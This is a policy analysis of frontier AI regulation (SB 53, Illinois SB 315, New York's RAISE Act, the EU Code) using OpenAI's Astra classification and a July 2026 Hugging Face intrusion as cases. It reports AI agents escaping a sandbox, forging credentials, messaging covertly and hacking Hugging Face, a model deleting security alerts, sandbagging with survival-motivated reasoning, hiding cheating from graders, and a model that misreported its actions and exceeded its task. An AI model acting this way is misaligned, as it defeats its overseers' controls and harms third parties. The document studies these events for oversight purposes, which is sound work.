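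A case under SB 53 would have faced two further difficulties. OpenAI had not said publicly which document was its legal framework in February, so it could argue that the Preparedness Framework was purely voluntary. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex used enough training compute for the law to apply. In May 2026, CSIS listed three models as above 10^26 operations, and GPT-5.3-Codex was not among them, although the list relied on outside estimates.

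The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public ruling on the claim.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Critics also raised the question of the Critical threshold before OpenAI did. After the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model appeared to have already met the definition of Critical. The founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High.

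On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the intrusion. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinions. It tightened network access and the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model could take actions, including during training.

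OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The Preparedness Framework requires a complete halt at Critical until the company has specified suitable safeguards. It is less clear about a model that might be Critical, requiring "additional safeguards" during development if OpenAI forecasts that the model will reach that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, linked the company's slower pace both to this evidence and to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting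 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computation for the new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, staff built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, a program that browsers use to run code from web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and, while taking it, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

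Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in February, because the targets were real software. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge how well Astra would do against others.

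The company concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. When it tested attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary customers would get Astra without this access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

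The pauses and restrictions followed from company policy, and OpenAI cited only the Preparedness Framework in its announcements of 7 August and 1 September. The EU Code forbids a signatory to proceed when risks are unacceptable by its own standards, but neither the Code nor SB 53 lists safeguards for a Critical model.

OpenAI's policy had not supplied such a list either. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Its September announcement describes the protections it thought necessary but cites no published standard for that level. In effect, OpenAI worked out what Critical required and decided that Astra met those requirements within the same few weeks, so outsiders had no earlier text to check the decision against. OpenAI did delay a valuable product to do this, which is evidence that the threshold constrained the company somewhat.

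### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back for its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release because of how the model behaved in internal tests. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

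Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify. Without knowing the tests or the required scores, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would hold back another model with the same results.

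The decision shows a gap in rules that rely on capability thresholds. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, but the High and Critical levels describe only what a model can do. A model could therefore become much less safe to release while staying at the same level. The Preparedness Framework covers such tendencies mainly through the safeguards required for capable models, and has no separate level for deception.

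No law is publicly known to have required OpenAI to hold the model back. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back models such as this one when the company needs "more time to meet our safety standards", which leaves a later release possible. By then, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

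### Why test results make difficult triggers

Two careful testers can get very different results from the same model. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is more than 24 times the lowest, whereas the EU expects estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30%.

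The software used to run a model during a test can matter just as much. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, when it ran on the standard software from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. If a law imposed duties at 80%, the choice of software would determine whether they applied. The standard software is better for comparing models, but the higher score may better reflect what a well-equipped user could achieve.

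Faults in a test raise similar problems. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms and lost access. It then found a key that staff had accidentally left in a log, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After staff removed the key, the model failed, and OpenAI recorded a failure. That result fairly measured the skill staff had meant to test, but real networks also contain forgotten keys, and finding one helps an attacker.

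A model may also behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions that tested its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Good behaviour in a staged situation is also less reassuring if the model recognised that it was staged, which limits what OpenAI could conclude from Astra's perfect record in the test above.

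### What developers do about uncertain results

Precautionary classification means applying a level's safeguards when tests can't rule out that a model has reached it. The argument for it is that if OpenAI wrongly treats a model as below High, criminals may get a powerful tool, which is worse than the needless checks some customers face if it wrongly treats a model as High. Precaution also lets a company act while the science of testing lags behind the models, a problem that Anthropic has acknowledged too.

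However, the method works only if the developer has already decided what the safeguards are. It was fairly easy to apply at High, where OpenAI had a standard ready, and much harder at Critical. A developer can also be cautious about one ability and lenient about another, as the dispute over long-range autonomy showed. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety margins but doesn't say how large they will be. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it mentions its past precautionary classifications as an example of a safety margin, without promising to make the same choice again.

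When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so declining to answer does not make a model appear less capable. On one biology test, it set the warning score at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. If it suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, its policy is to find a way around the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability.

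Outside testers can check a developer's methods and may find what its staff missed. OpenAI gave government institutes in the United States and Britain, as well as Irregular and Apollo, early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. But its Preparedness Framework provides for independent evaluation only where OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such evaluation is "available and feasible". The outside testers also had no say in the final classification.

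OpenAI has asked for some of these duties to apply to other developers too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company called on California to add rules to SB 53. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна) reports that it later proposed that, before crossing each new capability threshold, leading developers should have to prove that their safeguards are adequate and show that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Developers would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

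A rule based on perplexity would avoid some of the arguments over cheating and test software. But perplexity, like training compute, is a poor measure of particular dangerous skills, so the rule would still need tests of those skills and someone to decide what the results mean.

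## Independent audits and registration in Illinois and New York

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI tested Astra comes from OpenAI. California's SB 53 lets a developer report on its own tests without an outside check, as long as the report isn't misleading. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028 under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers. It is the first to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). New York does not require audits, but it has set up an office that can write further rules. Illinois and New York both require large developers to register.

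A developer would find it hard to avoid these laws by staying out of the states that passed them. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

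### What Illinois requires and when

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same developers as California's law and copies most of its duties, including the ten subjects that a framework must address. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, registration and the whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028. The Act gives no later date for transparency reports, so these also appear to start in 2027. A large developer would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028, but it can use the one it already has for California.

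A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the audit duty begins. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and must hire an auditor each year from 1 April 2029.

The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements. Since a developer must follow its framework, the auditor has to compare what the developer promised with what it did. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them directly. But a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer followed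 that description.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement of whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the authority to carry it out
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
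- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. The Act does not define "substantially", so two auditors could disagree about a developer that skipped one of fifty promised tests. The Act also does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is good.

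### The auditor's independence and access

A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract does, although a firm that earned ten times as much from advising a developer as from auditing it would have an obvious reason to be lenient. The EU Code's rule is broader because it also excludes evaluators with an operational or management dependence on the company.

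The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Illinois does not license auditors for this work, require developers to change auditors periodically, or stop an auditor's employees from going straight to work for a company they have audited.

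The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid the auditor's staff to copy them, take them away or make notes. The Act refers to "materials" and does not mention interviews with employees or direct access to the model. An auditor could argue that it needs both to assess internal controls, but securing them in the contract would be safer.

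Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. They would probably have to open an investigation to see the redacted material, which the developer must keep. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first report may not appear until well after January 2028.

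The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. A developer commits a violation if it fails to have an audit. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation, but it may describe a breach of the framework, which is one. The developer therefore pays for evidence that the state can use against it, and so has a reason to choose its auditor carefully. The Act does not penalise auditors for careless work.

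### New York's office and the fee that pays for it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the rewrite brought the Act into line with California's law. However, California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York could therefore have a better argument against a company whose framework promised only to consider relevant test results.

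New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, runs the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

New York's statement is mostly about the company, not its models. It gives the developer's names and addresses, three contacts for officials, and, if the company is privately held, the owners of at least 5%, including those who sold their stake in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, it lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model is transferred to a new owner or the information changes materially. Illinois requires nearly the same statement, but every year. Both states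 will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which would give the public an official record of who is covered. The EU had apparently not provided such a record by early October 2026.

New York will also charge registered developers "pro rata shares" of the office's direct and indirect costs, and Illinois will do the same for its agency. Neither law specifies whether the shares are equal or depend on a factor such as revenue. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua reports in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* that New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the Act. If eight developers shared that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

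A developer that does not file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. That is less than the fee in this example, but the office can also collect the unpaid fee, so the company would gain nothing by staying unregistered. For other violations, such as breaking its own framework, a large developer faces the same maximum penalties as in Illinois, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

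DIGIT can adopt regulations to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. DIGIT can therefore add to developers' reporting duties without new legislation, whereas in California the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. DIGIT probably could not require an audit, which is more than a reporting requirement, but it could probably require a developer to publish the results of an audit done for Illinois.

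### What New York had done by December 2026

In September, DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, staff from elsewhere in the department were already preparing for the law, and more would join within months.

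New York has opened registration for large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes an online portal where these developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. A state spokesperson would not explain how New York would act against a company that failed to register.

The department has also issued guidance. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers should file summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. The Act allows another reasonable schedule if the office agrees. As of early December, the office did not appear to have proposed any regulation using its power to add duties. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

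In November, Hochul also opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will contribute to the work. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that their research will include whether people can manipulate AI systems into producing dangerous results. The Paypers adds that they will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists can test a released model as any customer could, but they cannot see the developer's test logs or unreleased models. They can therefore challenge a company's conclusions but not establish whether it followed its own procedures, which is the Illinois auditor's main task.

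### What an audit could examine

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as part of a shift from transparency to verification. The extent of that verification depends on what the auditor examines.

An auditor could test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. It could check whether a company did what its framework or the law required. Or it could examine the company as a whole, including its security, its use of unreleased models and how its managers decide about risk. Illinois requires the second of these, a compliance audit, together with an assessment of internal controls. A developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model. A company could also have well-tested models but poor security that lets a thief copy the weights.

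In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company. They propose that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain from more auditing. This is a reason to be careful about their view of how much auditing is needed, but it does little to weaken their account of how to do it.

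Auditors need much more than published documents for an audit of this kind. Brundage and colleagues list access to the model's internals, records of how the company trained it and allocated computing power, minutes and other records of decisions, and interviews with staff. The amount of access should match the audit's scope and the confidence readers want from it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express that confidence. AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and examines risks across the whole organisation. They want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

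AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. That is a very demanding standard for companies with large amounts of private data and computing power, and the paper calls for research and trial audits to find out how to meet it.

SB 315 sets no assurance level, so developers and their auditors could do quite different amounts of work and still satisfy the Act. Readers would have to check the methods section of each published report to see how much they did.

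### One claim, checked two ways

Suppose a developer claims, "We ran the evaluations our framework requires." The framework requires staff to test each new model, with full elicitation, on the 40 practice networks from the earlier example before release. If the model breaks into 20 or more, the developer must filter out hacking requests. According to the developer's summary, the new model broke into 4, and the developer has released it without a filter.

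| Question | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests were necessary? | Accept the company's list | Draw up a list from the version of the framework in force at the time |
| Did staff run them? | Read the signed summary | Read the logs of every attempt and compare them with records of computer use |
| Did they test the right model? | Check the name in the summary | Compare the tested weights with the released ones |
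| Did they try hard enough? | Note that the summary mentions elicitation | Check the tools, the time allowed and how staff scored refusals, then repeat some attempts |
| Did the company act on the result? | Confirm that the test came before the release | Interview the staff who made the decision and read what they wrote at the time |

In the weak audit, the auditor finds a summary with the right title and date and confirms the claim. In the strong audit, the auditor sees from the logs that staff gave the model a single plain instruction and no tools. The auditor repeats the test with full elicitation, and the model gets into 22. The company's claim was false because its framework required full elicitation, and the company should have added the filter.

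If the framework had required only "testing on practice networks", the company would have complied, and an Illinois auditor would have had to report that it did, regardless of how thorough the testing was. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and compare the company with good practice elsewhere, so an auditor following their approach could still object.

The strong audit in this example is close to AAL-2. It would catch careless work and most exaggeration, but it might miss a company that ran the full test on other machines and hid a result it disliked. Comparing the logs with records of computer use makes this deception harder, unless the company has falsified those records too.

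An audit's result would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, withdraw it automatically when those conditions change, and do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Illinois requires only a yearly audit. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra within seven months of each other, so a report could describe tests of a model that most customers no longer used.

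### Objections to compulsory audits

There may not be enough auditors. They need to understand model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and the Frontier Model Forum has already warned of a shortage of outside evaluators. Unlike the EU Code, SB 315 has no exception for a company that searches and finds nobody suitable. But few companies will need an audit at first. CSIS's list of models trained with more than 10^26 operations included only two developers in May 2026, though the true number is probably higher. The audit duty also starts almost eighteen months after the Act was signed, and auditors can contract with outside experts.

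Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could work together on an audit, and call for a programme to accredit auditors. Two laws signed in California in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside checks on AI, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of auditors. A registry can help a developer find an auditor, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified people, many of whom work for the developers. A shortage of auditors is therefore more likely to lead to shallow audits than to no audits.

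The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick another one the next year. Illinois bars payment that depends on the audit's result, which removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor can still go easy on a client it hopes to keep. Requiring the report to name conflicts of interest helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

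One such way is to extend the fees that Illinois and New York already charge developers to cover the cost of supervision. A state could also collect the cost of audits, then choose and pay the auditors itself, so that they would have no reason to please the developer. The state would need enough expertise to choose well, which a small new agency may not have. Even so, this would address the conflict more directly than the rules in SB 315 do.

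Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality, because an auditor's laptop could hold details of an unreleased model or instructions for an attack the model had devised. But Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. They propose letting only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict agreement.

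SB 315 allows precautions of this kind and exempts any working papers that reach the state from its freedom of information law. It may protect developers too much. Auditors who cannot take notes will struggle to compare thousands of log entries with a written framework, or to defend their conclusions later. A better arrangement would let them keep notes on a secure machine in the developer's office. The state might also reasonably have received the full report, since it already receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

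The hardest objection to answer is that auditors have no agreed standard to measure companies against. SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is the language of accounting. Accountants have detailed rules on how a company should report its income, but there are no comparable rules on how many attempts a cyber evaluation needs or how large a safety margin should be, so the auditor measures the developer against its own framework. Compulsory audits also give developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the auditor must describe any material failure to follow them, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

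Supporters can answer that much of an audit does not depend on a settled standard. Auditors can check facts such as whether staff ran a test, on which model and with which tools, which outsiders currently have no reliable way of checking. Early audits could also show which practices work and help inform a standard. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they propose a body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed American companies.

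This answer justifies auditing facts, which is most of what Illinois requires, but not treating a favourable report as proof that a model is safe. Customers and investors may read it that way, particularly if they see only the high-level summary on the developer's website.

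## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion under the reporting rules

Auditors review a year of a developer's work, whereas incident reports should reach officials within days of something going wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion unprecedented, but California's law may not have required a report.

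### From the first signs to the full reports

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them in a sandbox without direct internet access. Most of the damage came from agents (models working on tasks with tools) that ran on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

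According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to their test. They ran commands on dozens of servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

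Two full reports followed on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page account from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation. OpenAI asked the outside groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about what happened before and after.

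Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using forbidden internet access and exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software service. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents that were using the same service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.

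### What each law counts as an incident

The American state laws use the term "critical safety incident". The text from the New York State Legislature lists four kinds, and METR's summary of California's law gives the same four:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
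- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting a "serious incident" that depend on the kind of harm. A developer must report the incident if its model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if the developer thinks it reasonably likely that the model did.

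| Rule | Event | First report due | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the danger |
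| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

Illinois will also allow 72 hours from 2027. The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.

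### California's definition applied to the facts

The intrusion does not fit the first three kinds of incident. OpenAI's timeline lists stolen credentials, data and code, but no model weights. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, but there is no sign that it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so no catastrophic risk materialized. OpenAI arguably lost control of the models for several days, but nobody is known to have been hurt. For the same reason, the 24-hour rule probably did not apply.

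The third kind would probably have covered the event if the agents had instead broken into a hospital's computers and one patient had been hurt because a machine stopped working. An attack on dozens of servers that injures no one does not meet the injury condition, although it may show just as much about what the models can do.

That leaves deception, which has several elements. The agents got past OpenAI's network controls and forged administrator credentials, so they clearly subverted controls. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating from the test's grader, and it calls these "deception attempts". A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that using a forged credential is ordinary hacking, and that fooling a grader to get a better score is different from deceiving the developer to escape its monitoring. Whether the models' conduct meets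 the deception element is therefore arguable, but the evidence that it does is fairly good.

The exclusion for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. The incident happened in an evaluation where OpenAI had prompted the models to attack software, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure whether they could exploit the software it gave them. It describes what they did to its own network as unintended. A broader reading that excluded any hacking during a hacking test would exempt the tests most likely to go wrong.

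The hardest element to assess is whether catastrophic risk was materially higher. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models are reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control", which supports reporting the incident. However, the law refers to a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the agents were looking for test answers and did not appear to seek either. A cautious developer would have reported the incident, but a court could reasonably find that the law did not require it.

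Even that conclusion assumes one of the models was a frontier model under the law. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but has not said that either took more than 10^26 operations to train. Neither was on CSIS's May list of models above that figure.

A narrow definition of incidents could help a small staff avoid missing an important report among hundreds of minor ones, and an injury is easier to establish than an increase in risk. But preventing catastrophes requires information from cases in which nobody was hurt. Lawmakers could expand the definition to include any case in which a model breaks into someone else's systems without permission, whether or not it causes injury. New York's new office might be able to require such reports under its power to add reporting duties.

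### The EU Code applied to the facts

The intrusion fits the Code much better, because the Code deals with cyberattacks directly. Agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's production systems. That is almost certainly a serious breach, so the five-day deadline would apply.

The other deadlines are less likely to apply. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance gives the rebuilding of physical infrastructure and the loss of patient records as examples of irreversible disruption. The guidance is only an analogy here because, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes, it does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. The theft of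 code and credentials might count as serious harm to property, but that would allow more time to report.

OpenAI could raise two objections. The first is that a cybersecurity breach is a reportable "incident" only if it also causes one of the harms listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Standard Intelligence's *Incident reporting* gives those harms as death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental-rights duties, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail. But the Code names serious breaches as a separate category with its own deadline, and a signatory that ignored that category would have trouble claiming to follow the Code.

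The second objection is stronger. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. However, the Code requires signatories to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". It is unclear whether a model with no planned release has a lifecycle in the Code's sense.

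The AI Office can avoid this problem by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls OpenAI's flagship. Sol's agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public data set. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI probably had to report the model's part in the breach. This would be true even though the test used a version with fewer safeguards, because the Code generally treats such versions as part of the same model.

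### When the clock started

The deadlines depend on what a developer has to know before it has "discovered" an incident. The table shows when a report would have been due if the deadline were counted from each of four dates. It treats New York's law as already in force and dates the late May observation to 26 May.

| What OpenAI's staff knew | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: an agent had forbidden internet access and was exchanging messages | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
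| 27 June: agents were using an internal service to reach other parts of the network | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken administrator control of that service | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July: agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The event in the last row is the most clearly reportable, since the first three mainly affected OpenAI's own systems and may not have qualified. The 5 July event has a stronger case than the two before it, because agents had used a forged credential to take over part of the network meant to contain them. If it was reportable, a report filed by New York's or the EU's deadline would have reached officials before the Hugging Face break-in began on 11 July. They might not have acted on it, but someone outside OpenAI would have had a reason to ask why testing had resumed.

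Under New York's wording, a developer that has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred cannot extend the deadline by putting off its formal decision. The wording still leaves room for dispute when one team has seen the messages and another has seen the break-in, but neither has all the facts. Under a rule based on discovery alone, a company could argue that nobody had discovered the incident until someone put those facts together.

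### What officials heard

Nothing public shows whether OpenAI reported the intrusion to California. OpenAI's timeline mentions no report to a regulator, but it lists mainly technical events, so the omission is weak evidence that no report was made. Developers and members of the public can file confidential reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could have filed one too. The statute, as reproduced on CounselStack, exempts these reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the Legislature and the governor can receive them, perhaps with trade secrets removed.

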